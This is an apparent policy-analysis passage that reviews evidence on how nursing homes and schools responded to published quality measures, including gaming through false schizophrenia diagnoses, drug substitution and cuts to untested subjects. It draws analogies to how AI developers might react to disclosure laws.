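State inspectors examine much more than the published measures covered. They visit each home unannounced about once a year, for four or five days, and check roughly 190 items under three headings: quality of care, quality of life, and administration. The published measures came mostly from the first heading and did not cover a home's social activities or its respect for residents' rights.

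Families could find some of the unreported information elsewhere. GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2002), a report by Congress's auditors, explains that CMS had posted inspectors' findings online since 1998 and had later added staffing levels. But the inspection findings were long and hard to compare between homes. In research on this programme, "unreported" therefore means harder to find and compare, not secret. The contrast between reported and unreported risks is probably sharper under an AI disclosure law, since a developer may publish nothing about a harm that the law doesn't mention.

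The homes also supplied the data behind their own scores. Staff assess each resident within 14 days of admission and at intervals afterwards, and CMS calculates the percentages from those assessments. GAO warned that earlier studies had found widespread errors in the assessments and asked CMS to postpone the national launch, but CMS went ahead. In the pilot states, almost a fifth of the homes with at least four very good scores and no very bad ones had a serious quality-of-care deficiency at a recent inspection. More recent research has found substantial underreporting of at least some problems, according to *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities*. A home that records less pain gets a better pain score even if its residents are in as much pain as before, so gaming could account for some of any improvement in the published figures.

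Besides publishing the scores, CMS advertised them in 71 daily newspapers and had contractors help homes improve on the published measures. In the pilot states, 52 per cent of homes asked for this help. In a survey, 78 per cent said they had made changes to improve quality during the pilot, and 77 per cent said the initiative was partly responsible. In the multitask model, publication raised what a home could gain from work on the reported measures, and the free help made that work easier. Studies of the programme measure the combined effect of publication and help, so they may overstate what publication alone would do.

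### Short-stay patients before and after

Werner, Konetzka and Kruse (2009) compared care for short-stay patients at 13,683 facilities before and after CMS published the scores. They used the three published measures (pain, delirium and walking) and nine clinical measures that CMS did not publish.

Overall, both reported and unreported care improved. The gains in unreported care were larger in homes that scored well on the published measures or had improved on them. In low-scoring homes, unreported care stayed the same or got worse.

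An average can hide such a split. For example, if 70 out of 100 homes improved by two points on an unreported measure and the other 30 worsened by one, the average home would improve by 1.1 points, but residents in 30 homes would get worse care. Those could well be the homes that were already the worst. Werner and colleagues concluded that public reporting may widen the gap between good and bad homes.

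The multitask model can account for this if reported and unreported work interact differently in different homes. A well-run home might respond to its pain score by having nurses examine every patient more carefully each morning. The nurses would then notice breathing trouble and infections too, so the reported work would help the unreported work. A home short of nurses may be able to check for pain only by skipping something else. The same disclosure rule would then produce spillover in the first home and displacement in the second.

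The study can't show that publication caused either change, because CMS launched the scores nationally and left no similar homes without them for comparison. Some of the declines the researchers measured had also begun before the reform. Suppose the share of patients with some unreported problem fell by one point a year, from 15 per cent in 1999 to 12 per cent in 2002, and then to 11 per cent in 2003, after publication. The last drop would match the earlier trend. But if the rate would have levelled off without publication, that drop would be a real gain. Data from these homes alone can't show whether the earlier trend would have continued.

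The split between strong and weak homes has a similar problem. A home that hires a good director of nursing will probably improve on both published and unpublished measures. Reported and unreported care would then rise and fall together across homes even if nobody looked at the scores.

### Inspectors' citations in the pilot states

The programme began in only six states, so for part of 2002 some homes had published scores and others did not. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, used the introduction of the scores to test the multitask model. She found that homes improved on the reported dimensions of quality and got worse on the unreported ones. She found no evidence that they had cut the resources they put into care, which suggests that they shifted effort towards the reported dimensions instead of saving money. Demand for places also became sensitive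 to changes in the scores, so homes had something to gain from improving them.

A related paper gives the design and the sizes in more detail. Lu, in *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, studied 5,434 homes that inspectors visited between January and September 2002. When inspectors find that a home falls below the minimum standard on an item, they issue a citation. Lu counted citations, and combined two accidents of timing:

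- The pilot had reached some states and not others. She left out states that already had report cards of their own, because homes there had less to react to.
- Inspectors visited some homes before the pilot began in April and others after it. Homes with early and late inspections looked alike in their 2001 records, so she treats the timing as random.

Together they let her compare late-inspected with early-inspected homes, in the pilot states and in the others, using difference-in-differences. Before April, citations followed parallel trends in the two groups of states. Afterwards, citations rose in the pilot states and fell elsewhere.

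| Outcome | Estimated effect of the pilot |
|---|---|
| Residents with bladder or bowel problems | Down about 1 percentage point, from an average of 4.6 per cent |
| Residents confined to bed | Down |
| Residents needing help with daily activities, needing help to move, or depressed | No significant change |
| All citations | Up 1.2 per inspection |
| Unreported items under quality of care | Almost no change |
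| Unreported items under quality of life and administration | Up |

Any damage was therefore to quality of life and administration. Lu suggests that two effects cancelled out under quality of care. Some unreported clinical work benefited because it shares methods with the reported work, while other clinical work lost nursing time to it. Quality of life and administration have less in common with treating a medical condition, so the loss of time outweighed any gain there.

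The extra 1.2 citations include the fall in the other states, so citations in the pilot states rose by less than 1.2. If something specific to the other states caused that fall, the estimate is too high.

Six states at most is also a small number for a study of this kind. Each state runs its own inspections, so if one state's inspectors became stricter in the summer of 2002, that could change the result, however many homes they visited. Lu allows for similarities between homes in the same state, but the usual correction is unreliable when so few states adopt a policy. However, a general rise in strictness should also have increased quality-of-care citations, which barely changed.

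The evidence that reported quality improved is weaker than it looks. Lu counts bladder and bowel problems, confinement to bed and depression as reported measures, but none of them is on the list that CMS gives for November 2002. Of her five health measures, the one on daily activities matches that list most closely, and it showed no significant change. Lu plausibly argues that homes may ignore a published measure that is very hard to improve, and that even excellent nursing can't restore independence to someone who can no longer move. But the significant gains may then have been spillovers into areas of care that the published measures didn't cover.

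Citations are also only a rough measure of harm. Inspectors grade them from the potential for minimal harm up to immediate jeopardy, but a simple count gives a missing form the same weight as a serious injury. Lu uses "teaching to the test" as a neutral description and notes that residents might benefit if the published conditions are the ones that matter most to their health.

### Nonprofit homes responded in the same way

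Economists have often argued that people can trust a nonprofit more on things they can't check. Its managers can't keep the profits, so they have less reason to skimp on quality that people can't see. On that view, nonprofit homes should have shifted less effort towards the published scores than for-profit homes did.

Lu found no significant difference in how the 1,035 nonprofit and 4,244 for-profit homes in her sample responded to disclosure. Citations for quality of life and administration rose in both groups. Nonprofits had fewer citations to begin with, so ownership does seem to matter for the level of care.

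Her preferred explanation is an old model of nonprofit hospitals, in which managers want to serve as many people as possible, and serve them well, while breaking even. If families choose homes by their published scores, even a manager who cares only about helping people has a reason to move effort towards those scores, because doing so fills beds. The model also predicts that the homes would fill more beds after disclosure. Total bed days did rise, but not by a statistically significant amount.

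Donors didn't seem to correct the problem. Nonprofits that got more of their revenue from donations tended to do worse on the unreported items, perhaps because donors also judge a home by what is easy to see. The evidence is thin, since only 542 of the 1,035 nonprofits reported donation figures, and donations were typically 2 to 3 per cent of revenue.

This is a reason to doubt that an AI developer's public-interest mission would by itself protect unreported safety work. The mission may affect how much of that work the company does in the first place, but the company might still shift staff away from it when a law makes other work more visible.

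### Why the studies disagree

Werner and colleagues and Lu mostly looked at different things, as the table shows.

| | Werner, Konetzka and Kruse | Lu's study of nonprofits |
|---|---|---|
| Unreported outcomes | Nine clinical measures | Inspectors' citations, including quality of life and administration |
| Residents | Short-stay patients | Everyone in the home |
| Comparison | The same homes before and after | Pilot states against other states |
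| Period | Before and after the scores appeared | January to September 2002 |
| Result for unreported quality | Better on average, but not in low-scoring homes | Worse outside clinical care, about the same within it |

The two studies' findings differ least on unreported clinical care, which both covered. Werner and colleagues found some improvement in it, and Lu found almost no change. The decline Lu found was in matters such as residents' quality of life, which clinical measures would miss. It is quite possible that pain scores led nurses to examine patients more closely, improving other medical care, while the same nurses had less time for residents who wanted company.

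The type of resident may also matter. Short-stay patients need intensive medical care for a few weeks, and the three published measures cover much of what their rehabilitation is meant to achieve. For someone who will live in the home for years, meals, privacy and company make up much more of daily life, and none of the published measures covers these.

Timing could explain some of the rest. Lu's data stop about five months after the pilot began, too soon for most homes to have hired and trained many more nurses, so she may have measured displacement when it was greatest. Her result could then be consistent with a lasting improvement, though nobody can infer a later recovery from her data.

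Grabowski and Town's *Does Information Matter?* (2011) makes Lu's account harder to accept in full. The study used the same staggered start but followed homes from 1999 to 2005, and found that the scores were generally largely unrelated to quality of care or consumer demand. Homes facing more competition improved more than homes facing less. The multitask model would predict this, because a home with no rivals nearby gains little from a good score. But Lu found that demand became sensitive to the scores. If demand hardly responded, as Grabowski and Town report, it is less clear why homes would have neglected other work to improve their scores. Managers may have expected families to care more about the scores than they did, especially in the first few months, when CMS was advertising heavily and counted ten times as many visits to its nursing home pages.

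The before-and-after study by Werner and colleagues supports only the conclusion that unreported clinical care for short-stay patients did not fall sharply across the country, and that low-scoring homes did not share in the gains. It can't establish how much of this was due to publication. Lu's study is better designed to identify a cause, and it supports the claim that the programme led to more citations outside clinical care in a few states over a few months. It doesn't show that the effect lasted, or that residents were worse off overall.

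### Extra staff while the inspectors are there

Lu (2023) told a Senate committee in *Written Testimony of Susan Feng Lu* that the one-to-five-star rating CMS introduced in 2008 relies heavily on inspectors' citations. Failings in quality of life and administration therefore now count towards the rating families see. This gives homes a reason to attend to a much wider range of work, but inspectors see that work only for a few days a year.

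In the working paper *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, Chen and Dillender (2025) examined what homes do during those days. They used payroll and patient records for nearly every nursing home in the country, and compared each home with itself on the same day of the week in the same month and year. For a home inspected on a Tuesday in March, for example, the baseline is an ordinary Tuesday that same March.

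Homes brought in more staff of every main type, from nurses to social workers and dietitians. On the day of the largest response, nurses worked 10.2 more hours in total than usual, about a quarter of the normal difference between a weekday and a weekend, and nurse assistants worked 6.6 more. Homes also admitted 9 per cent fewer people. Temporary discharges, in which a resident leaves and returns within two weeks, rose by 4 per cent, and most of these residents spent the time in hospital. With more staff and fewer residents present, each resident had more staff time. Vaccination rates also rose.

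Nearly all of this stopped as soon as the inspection ended. The next day, staff hours returned to normal or slightly below. The rise in vaccination rates faded within two weeks, as new residents replaced the vaccinated ones.

Homes put in more effort on the days when someone is watching. They don't seem to run much below their normal staffing afterwards, so most of the extra effort is a short-lived addition. But a rating that inspectors give during such a week will make the home's everyday care look better than it is. An AI developer could similarly expand its testing shortly before a system card is due and cut it back after release, so that readers of the card would see only the busy period.

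The inspections are officially unannounced, but they last several days, so a home can call in extra staff once one has begun. Some homes may also know in advance when inspectors will arrive. Chen and Dillender couldn't test this properly because the recorded start dates are unreliable, but temporary discharges and vaccinations peaked earlier than staff hours did, a possible sign of some preparation.

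The staffing response was larger in for-profit homes, in homes with poor earlier ratings, in areas with more competition, and where more staff were available to hire. Lu, by contrast, found that nonprofits responded to report cards just as much as other homes. For-profit managers may be more willing than nonprofit managers to bring in staff for a week, which is a different decision from redirecting the work of existing staff.

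If homes already behaved like this in 2002, Lu's extra citations have another possible explanation. Homes in the pilot states may have put less effort into impressing inspectors once they also had to worry about published scores. Citations would then have risen even if residents' everyday lives stayed the same. Her data can't distinguish this from a real decline in quality.

Inspection ratings still contain useful information. Because people tend to choose a home near where they live, Chen and Dillender compared patients who lived closer to a highly rated home with patients who lived closer to a poorly rated one, in a sample of 5.6 million cases. They estimate that staying in a highly rated home lowers the risk of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5 per cent. The ratings predicted deaths better among homes that reacted less to inspections. Overall, they explained about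 a tenth of the variation between homes in their effect on mortality, so families are better off using them, even though they leave out a great deal.

In the August 2025 version of the paper, Chen and Dillender also followed homes after inspectors cited them for one of 14 common failings. Some citations led to lasting improvement on the cited item, but others had little effect, particularly where the standard was vague and the fines were low. Chen and Dillender found little sign that a citation improved or worsened a home's performance on other items.

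## The published measure of antipsychotic drug use

In 2012, ten years after its first quality scores, CMS began publishing the share of each nursing home's residents who received antipsychotic drugs. These drugs treat schizophrenia and similar disorders, but homes often used them to quiet residents with dementia. The published rate fell by more than a third in seven years. Meanwhile, more residents took other drugs that can sedate, and homes reported more residents as having schizophrenia, a diagnosis that removed them from the count. The shift to other drugs may be displacement, while the extra diagnoses are gaming, at least where homes made them up.

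### Why CMS singled out antipsychotics

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not approved antipsychotics for dementia, and it gives them its most serious warning because they raise the risk of death in elderly patients with the condition, but nursing homes used them anyway. *Nursing Homes’ Inappropriate Use of Antipsychotic Drugs Poses a Risk to Residents* (2026), a report by the Department of Health and Human Services Office of Inspector General, describes a home that gave one to a woman over 100 because she carried dolls and called them her babies. A director of nursing told inspectors that medication was the fastest and easiest approach.

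In 2011 the same watchdog had found that 83 per cent of Medicare claims for the newer antipsychotics in nursing homes were for uses the FDA had not approved. CMS says that this finding and pressure from advocates led it to set up the National Partnership to Improve Dementia Care in Nursing Homes in early 2012. It combined staff training, state campaigns and closer inspection. According to AHRQ (2024), a federal health research agency, the Partnership's first goal was to cut antipsychotic use among long-stay residents by 15 per cent within the year. *Public Reporting of NH Antipsychotic Use* (Lucas, Bowblis and colleagues, 2019) says that each home's rate of antipsychotic use was first published in July 2012. In 2015 CMS added the rate to its five-star rating.

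CMS left residents with schizophrenia, Huntington's disease or Tourette's syndrome out of the measure, because antipsychotics may be the right treatment for them and it didn't want to penalise homes for taking them in. But the homes supplied the diagnoses themselves, in the same assessments where they recorded who had received antipsychotics in the past seven days. CMS accepted a diagnosis even if nothing else in the resident's medical records supported it.

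### The published rate fell, and most of the fall was real

AMDA's *Antipsychotic Drug Use in Nursing Homes* (2019) gives the official figures. The share of long-stay residents outside the three excluded groups who received an antipsychotic fell from 23.9 per cent in the last quarter of 2011 to 14.6 per cent in the last quarter of 2018. The decline then seems to have stopped, since the rate was still 14.64 per cent when CMS announced a new method in June 2025.

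The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Long-Term Trends of Psychotropic Drug Use in Nursing Homes* (2022) offers a check on these figures. The office counted antipsychotic prescriptions that pharmacies filled and billed to Medicare for long-stay residents aged 65 or over, regardless of diagnosis, so a home can't lower the count by recording a different one. It also counted anticonvulsants, which treat epilepsy and some kinds of nerve pain, and psychotropic drugs as a whole, meaning any drug that affects mental processes and behaviour.

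| Share of long-stay residents receiving | 2011 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Antipsychotics, published rate | 23.9% (last quarter) | 14.6% (last quarter of 2018) |
| Antipsychotics, from pharmacy claims | 31% | 22% (2019) |
| Anticonvulsants, from pharmacy claims | 28% | 40% (2019) |
| Any psychotropic drug, from pharmacy claims | About 80% | About 80% (2019) |

Both antipsychotic counts fell by about nine percentage points, so false diagnoses can't explain most of the fall, although the two counts aren't strictly comparable. The claims count is higher partly because it covers a whole year instead of seven days. Shireman, Roma and colleagues also found that fewer residents with dementia started on antipsychotics after 2012 (*Impact of national partnership to improve dementia care on antipsychotic use duration*, 2026).

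It is much less clear that the Partnership caused the fall. *Association of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services’ National Partnership* (Maust, Kim and colleagues, 2018) compared prescribing trends before and after the Partnership's launch among about 637,000 people in long-term care between 2009 and 2014. Antipsychotic use was already falling by about half a percentage point a quarter before the launch, and the fall slowed to about 0.3 points a quarter afterwards.

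Antipsychotic use was also falling before 2015, when it began to count towards the star rating. Fashaw, Shireman and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Changing the CMS Nursing Home Compare 5-Star Ratings*, found significant declines among white, Black and Hispanic residents with dementia before the change, and further declines in the quarter when it took effect. By then each home's rate had been public for over two years, so the earlier declines don't rule out an effect of publication.

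A slower decline after 2012 doesn't prove that the campaign failed. Doctors may have stopped the easiest prescriptions first, and without the campaign the decline might have ended altogether. Like the 2002 scores, the campaign was launched nationally, so there were no unaffected homes for comparison.

### More residents took anticonvulsants

Maust and colleagues also tracked mood stabilisers, largely anticonvulsants. Use of these drugs was growing before 2012 and grew faster afterwards, reaching about a fifth of residents by the end of 2014. In the inspector general's longer series, anticonvulsant use kept rising after 2015.

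Several of these drugs carry their own FDA warnings, about harms such as liver failure, vision loss and suicidal thoughts. *When Less is More, but Still Not Enough* (2019), a commentary in a journal of long-term care medicine, argues that the replacements are more worrying than the antipsychotics because there is even less evidence that they help with the behaviour of people with dementia. It also points out that nobody had shown an increase in care without drugs, which the Partnership had hoped to encourage.

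Substitution is plausible here because a home that stops giving a resident antipsychotics still has to deal with the shouting or wandering that prompted them. Giving a different drug takes almost no staff time compared with patiently attending to the resident. Unlike displacement in the multitask model, substitution doesn't depend on competition for staff. Even a home with plenty of nurses could switch drugs, because another drug can serve the same purpose and CMS published a rate only for antipsychotics.

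The national figures fit this account but don't establish it. The share of residents taking at least one psychotropic drug could have stayed at 80 per cent without any substitution, because a resident on an antidepressant and an antipsychotic still counts after the antipsychotic stops, even if nothing replaces it.

The timing also fits poorly with the idea that homes replaced antipsychotics with mood stabilisers because of the campaign. If they had, antipsychotic use should have fallen faster once mood stabiliser use began rising faster. In Maust and colleagues' data, it fell more slowly. Perhaps the earlier decline was running out and substitutes kept it going, but this is a guess.

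Pain treatment could account for much of the rise. Most of the growth in mood stabilisers came from gabapentin, an anticonvulsant that doctors often prescribe for pain, and in those years American doctors were looking for alternatives to opioids. The inspector general's staff didn't review medical records, so they couldn't tell why residents received the drugs or whether the prescriptions were appropriate. A better test would follow residents who stopped taking an antipsychotic and check whether they started an anticonvulsant soon afterwards, and whether this happened more often in homes with more to gain from a better rate.

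CMS had anticipated the problem and told inspectors in its guidance that the use of other psychotropic drugs should not rise during efforts to reduce antipsychotics, unless residents had a clinical need for them. Inspectors could look for such a rise during a visit, but families comparing homes saw no rate for anticonvulsants.

### Residents with new schizophrenia diagnoses

Suppose a home has 100 long-stay residents, none with an excluded diagnosis, and 30 of them take antipsychotics, so its rate is 30 per cent. If staff then record schizophrenia for 20 of those 30 without changing anyone's medication, the home has 10 users among the 80 residents who still count, and its rate drops to 12.5 per cent.

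Schizophrenia usually appears in the teens or early adulthood, so many new cases among people in their eighties are suspicious. The number of residents that nursing homes reported as having schizophrenia rose by 35 per cent between 2015 and 2019, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General. The number with no matching diagnosis in their Medicare records for that year or the year before nearly tripled, from 6,465 to 19,009. More than three-quarters of the residents without a matching diagnosis had a claim for an antipsychotic. In 99 homes, at least a fifth of residents had an unsupported diagnosis. One five-star home reported 36 residents with schizophrenia, but only three had a matching Medicare record.

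Some of the increase came before the rate affected any home's star rating. *The Relationship Between Dementia, Race, and Schizophrenia Labeling in Nursing Homes* (Fashaw, Shireman and colleagues, 2020) examined assessments from 2011 to 2015 and found that reported schizophrenia rose by 12.3 per cent among residents with dementia and 9.3 per cent among those without. Black residents were more likely to have the label. The small gap between residents with and without dementia probably understates the Partnership's effect, because a false diagnosis improves a home's rate in either case.

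Chen and Grabowski (2023), in *Nursing homes underreport antipsychotic use but overreport diagnoses qualifying for appropriate use*, compared homes' assessments with Medicare claims for 238,778 residents in 2018 and 2019. Claims from the preceding year supported only 54.8 per cent of the schizophrenia diagnoses that homes reported. In about 16 per cent of the cases where both sources showed antipsychotic use, the qualifying diagnosis appeared only in the home's assessment. Homes also failed to report about 12 per cent of the antipsychotic use in the claims. These mismatches don't prove that homes lied, because records from private Medicare plans are incomplete, for instance, and the assessments' seven-day window misses some drug use.

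The HHS Office of Inspector General found direct evidence of intent in reports of 40 inspections between 2018 and 2021 (*Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia*, 2026). Staff at several homes admitted adding schizophrenia diagnoses to improve their ratings. In one home, the reported rate of antipsychotic use dropped from over 80 per cent to 5 per cent within a few years as staff systematically relabelled residents. Some homes had software that alerted nurses when a resident on an antipsychotic lacked the diagnosis. At two homes, company officials told staff to use the diagnosis for anyone with one of more than 200 conditions under a "schizophrenia umbrella", including epilepsy and alcoholism.

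The false labels harmed residents and distorted the figures. Clinicians sometimes attributed symptoms of an infection to schizophrenia before assessing the resident properly, and residents with dementia missed out on suitable care. The watchdog picked the 40 inspections partly because they involved this kind of misconduct, so they can't show how common it was. The industry's lobbying group made the same objection in The Spokesman-Review's *Nursing homes falsely label patients schizophrenic to sedate them, OIG says*.

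### Audits, and a new way of counting

CMS identified the practice in 2016 and tried out inspections aimed at it, but the homes' own diagnoses still determined which residents the measure included. In 2022 it ran pilot audits of homes' records and found residents whose dementia symptoms had been recorded as symptoms of schizophrenia. It made the audits routine in early 2023 (Seitz, 2023) and began lowering the quality ratings of homes that failed them.

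It is hard to tell whether the audits worked. The inspections in the 2026 report all took place before the audits became routine, and CMS doesn't publish each home's audit findings, although the inspector general has asked it to.

On 28 January 2026 CMS replaced the measure. CMS's *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025) explains that the new version adds insurance claims to the homes' assessments, and that a diagnosis removes a resident from the count only if claims support it. CMS calculated that this would raise the national rate from 14.64 to 16.98 per cent. The difference of 2.3 points roughly indicates how much use the old measure had missed, and equals about a quarter of the fall between 2011 and 2018. Some of the difference arises because the new measure covers a longer period, a whole quarter of pharmacy records, according to Provider's *Understanding the Long Stay Antipsychotic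 Quality Measure*.

The new method is harder to manipulate, because a nurse can't change the rate just by ticking a box. But a doctor could still bill for a false diagnosis, and some medical directors in the 2026 report had diagnosed schizophrenia only to justify the drugs. The change also created new errors. A home now gets a worse rate if a hospital prescribes an antipsychotic and a pharmacy fills the order, even if the resident never takes it. WHCA's *CMS Updates Long Stay Antipsychotic Measure Calculation* says that CMS corrected the figures in spring 2026 because they wrongly included some residents with a history of schizophrenia. AHCA/NCAL's *Hospice Exclusion Correction Announced for the Long-Stay Antipsychotic Measure* describes another error, involving hospice patients who made up about 2 per cent of the residents counted. CMS plans to fix it on 28 October.

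In March 2026, under pressure from the industry and Congress, CMS was also considering loosening the rules again by letting homes stop reporting antipsychotic use that they could show was appropriate. Depending on what proof CMS accepted, homes could again use their own paperwork to determine which residents were counted.

None of these changes deals with anticonvulsants. In 2022 CMS agreed to the inspector general's recommendation that it evaluate psychotropic drug use more widely, but the 2026 measure still counts only antipsychotics. Better checks on diagnoses could even encourage homes that can no longer hide antipsychotic use to switch residents to drugs the measure doesn't count.

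### When a measure leaves out a close substitute

A regulator that wants to reduce a harm but measures only one way of causing it should also track the alternatives a firm could easily use instead. Here, that would mean publishing rates for antipsychotics and anticonvulsants side by side. A single rate for all psychotropic drugs would be too crude, because it would include antidepressants and many other drugs that residents may need.

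This applies when a company still wants the result that the measured practice gave it. Suppose a law made chatbot companies report how often their products plead with users not to leave. A company that wanted to keep people talking could remove the pleading and make the chatbot more flattering. Biological weapons are different, because no developer benefits when its model helps someone make one. A developer might still neglect other risks while working on that one, but it would have no reason to look for another way to cause the same harm.

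## School tests and emergency department targets

CMS published nursing homes' scores and relied mostly on families choosing a home to put pressure on them. American schools and English hospitals also faced official penalties for bad results. A school that kept failing under the No Child Left Behind Act could be forced to close, and English hospital managers could lose their jobs over waiting times. Schools responded by taking teaching time from subjects that didn't count toward their results, though it isn't clear that children learned less in those subjects. Two researchers looked for similar neglect in English emergency departments and found none.

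### Chicago's tests before the national law

The No Child Left Behind Act, which President George W. Bush signed in January 2002, required states to test pupils every year from third to eighth grade (roughly ages eight to fourteen) and to report whether each school was making "adequate yearly progress" towards proficiency in reading and maths. If a school fell short for several years in a row, its district had to let children move to another public school and provide extra tutoring. Schools that still didn't improve could be closed or given new staff and a new curriculum.

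Chicago had started something similar in 1996. The city put a school on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of its pupils met the national norm in reading on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a commercial multiple-choice exam. In the first year 71 elementary schools went on probation. If a school on probation didn't improve, its teachers could lose their posts. Pupils in third, sixth and eighth grade also had to reach a minimum in reading and maths to move up a year.

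*Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002) compared Chicago's scores with their earlier trend and with scores in five other midwestern cities that had no such policy. Relative to those cities, Chicago's maths scores rose by about 0.35 standard deviations and its reading scores by about 0.25. A gain of 0.25 standard deviations moves an average pupil ahead of about ten more pupils in every hundred.

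The pupils also took a state exam that Chicago didn't use to decide promotion or probation, and their scores on it did not jump. They had been catching up with pupils in other poor urban districts in Illinois since before the policy, and in most grades they continued at about the same pace. In Chicago's best schools, state exam scores fell below their earlier trend.

Jacob looked at individual questions on the Iowa test to see where the gains came from. Between the earlier cohorts and 1998, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on maths questions about basic skills, such as computation, and by 1.7 points on more complex ones, such as estimation and word problems. The state exam reportedly put more weight on the complex questions. In reading, the type of question made little difference, but pupils improved almost twice as much on the last fifth of the Iowa test as on the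 first fifth. Jacob takes this as a sign that they were trying harder for longer.

Only some of this was gaming. If a teacher chooses fractions because they are on the test, her pupils still learn to add fractions. But a child who concentrates to the end of a reading test because she fears repeating the year gets a better score without necessarily reading any better.

### Subjects that didn't count in Chicago

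The policy didn't cover science or social studies, and Chicago didn't test those subjects in every grade. Jacob therefore compared fourth-graders in 1996 and 1997, and eighth-graders in 1996 and 1998, adjusting for students' backgrounds.

| Subject on the Iowa test | Did it count? | Change in score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | Yes | +0.23 |
| Reading | Yes | +0.17 |
| Science | No | +0.08 |
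| Social studies | No | +0.05 |

Scores rose in all four subjects. Jacob argues that the smaller gains in science and social studies show that schools shifted resources away from them. But the gap would also have widened if schools had put more effort into maths and reading and the same effort as before into science. A firm can likewise widen the gap between two safety teams either by moving testers from one to the other or by hiring new testers for one. Showing displacement requires an estimate of how much science scores would have risen without the policy. Jacob had six years of earlier scores for maths and reading, but his science comparison uses only one year before the policy and one year after it, and includes no other city.

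The results for weaker pupils are better evidence of displacement. Pupils who had earlier scored in the bottom tenth nationally gained 0.08 standard deviations less in science than pupils from the top half in similar schools, so in the better schools their science scores hardly changed. They were only 0.03 behind in maths, and they kept up in reading. These pupils were the most at risk of repeating a year, so teachers had the most reason to give them extra reading and maths. The pupils may also have saved their energy for the exams they had to pass.

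Schools also changed which pupils counted. Many children in special education skipped the Iowa test or took it without their scores counting. By 1998 the policy had raised the share of pupils in special education by between 1.6 and 3.5 percentage points, depending on grade, from a base of 12 to 14 per cent. Among sixth-graders with low earlier scores, placements rose by half in the worst schools and did not rise in the best. This resembles the nursing homes' use of schizophrenia diagnoses, although some of the children may have needed the help. Teachers also held more pupils back before they reached a grade where the test counted. In fourth, fifth and seventh grade, the share repeating the year rose from just over 1 per cent to over 3 per cent in 1997.

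### How teachers spent the week

No Child Left Behind applied to every state at once, which left no unaffected state for comparison. Dee, Jacob and Schwartz (2012), in *The Effects of NCLB on School Resources and Practices*, instead used states that, like Illinois, had already attached consequences to test scores, because the new law should have changed less there. They measured how far each state departed from its earlier trend after 2002, and compared the departures in states with and without such a system before the law.

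Their data on teaching came from a national survey that asked elementary teachers how many hours a week they spent on each subject. The survey ran four times between 1993 and 2008, so teachers didn't have to remember how they used to teach or judge whether the law had changed it. The last column below converts the estimates into minutes, using the average of about 21.8 hours a week that teachers spent on the four subjects.

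| Subject | Share of core teaching time, 1999–2000 | Estimated effect by 2007–08 | Minutes a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and English | 47.6% | +2.3 points | +30 |
| Maths | 26.1% | +1.3 points (not significant) | +17 |
| Science | 12.5% | −1.7 points | −22 |
| Social studies | 13.7% | −1.9 points | −25 |

Science and social studies each lost about a seventh of their time, though the science estimate is only weakly significant. In schools where most children came from poor families, social studies lost more, about 3.5 points, and science showed no significant change. Dee and Jacob (2010) had already reported the same shift towards reading.

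The law also led districts to spend about $570 more per pupil by 2008, an increase of roughly 7 per cent, with most or all of the extra money coming from states and localities. Teachers' pay went up and more of them had master's degrees, but classes didn't get smaller and the total time spent on the four subjects didn't change. Because teaching time didn't grow, this is close to the case in the multitask model where the firm's total effort is fixed, even though spending rose.

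### What the school districts reported

The most quoted figures on lost teaching time are larger. They come from the Center on Education Policy, a research group in Washington, whose *Instructional Time in Elementary Schools* (2008) uses a survey of 349 districts from the winter of 2006–07. Since the law took effect, 36 per cent of districts had cut social studies in elementary schools, by an average of 76 minutes a week, and 28 per cent had cut science, by an average of 75 minutes. Some had cut art, music, physical education or break time.

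The averages cover only the districts that made cuts, and most districts reported no cut in either subject. A cut of 76 minutes in 36 per cent of districts averages about 27 minutes a week across all districts, and the science cut averages 21. These figures are close to Dee and colleagues' estimates of 25 and 22. Part of the match must be coincidence, because the survey records the whole change since 2002, while Dee and colleagues estimate only the extra change in states where the consequences were new.

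The two sources differ on added time. The same arithmetic gives nearly two hours a week of extra reading and maths per district, but only about one hour of cuts elsewhere. Either the school week got longer or officials remembered the additions better than the cuts. Dee and colleagues found no increase in total core teaching time, which suggests that the officials' memory was faulty.

The wording of the question also seems to matter. *Initial Impacts of No Child Left Behind on Elementary Science Education* quotes a 2006 report by the same group, in which 71 per cent of districts said they had reduced elementary teaching time in other subjects. In the later survey, only 44 per cent had added time for reading or maths and cut time for something else. The two figures measure different things, but the difference is a reason not to rely on the 71 per cent.

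District offices may not know how much time each subject gets in the classroom. Blank (2013) points out in *Science Instructional Time Is Declining in Elementary Schools* that individual teachers sometimes decide this.

Some states also counted science results in their ratings of schools. Judson (2013), in *The Relationship Between Time Allocated for Science in Elementary Schools and State Accountability Policies*, sorted states by how much those results counted. Fourth-grade teachers were more likely to spend at least four hours a week on science in states where fourth-grade science counted. They spent about as long on reading and maths as teachers elsewhere, so the extra science time doesn't seem to have come from those subjects. States that value science might both teach more of it and choose to count it, so counting it may not have caused the difference. But a general enthusiasm for science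 wouldn't explain why teachers in Kentucky, according to research that Jacob cites, moved maths and science time between grades to match the grade in which the state tested each subject.

### Lost time and lost learning

Losing 22 minutes a week does not necessarily mean learning less science, because children who read better may get more from a science book, and a teacher may drop the least useful part of the lesson. *Under Pressure*, by Reback, Rockoff and Schwartz, compares scores at similar schools under different amounts of pressure, using national tests that carried no consequences for the school. The pressure differed because each state set its own pass rates and rules, so a school that was almost certain to pass in one state might have been close to failing in another.

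Pressure had positive or neutral effects on achievement in reading, maths and science, and on how much children enjoyed learning. According to Dee and colleagues' summary of this research, science scores were up to 0.07 standard deviations higher in schools on the margin of passing. The difference is small, but displacement would have lowered science scores. Schools under pressure gave more time to specialist teachers in the tested subjects and less to whole-class teaching. Teachers without tenure also worked longer hours, so some of the extra effort came from their own time and not from science.

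All the schools in this comparison were under the same law, so the comparison can't show whether the law as a whole helped or harmed science. If every school cut science time by the same amount, comparing schools under more and less pressure would not reveal the cut. Reback and colleagues also didn't report results for social studies, which lost at least as much time as science. Chicago's social studies scores rose a little, but there is no good estimate of how they would have changed otherwise.

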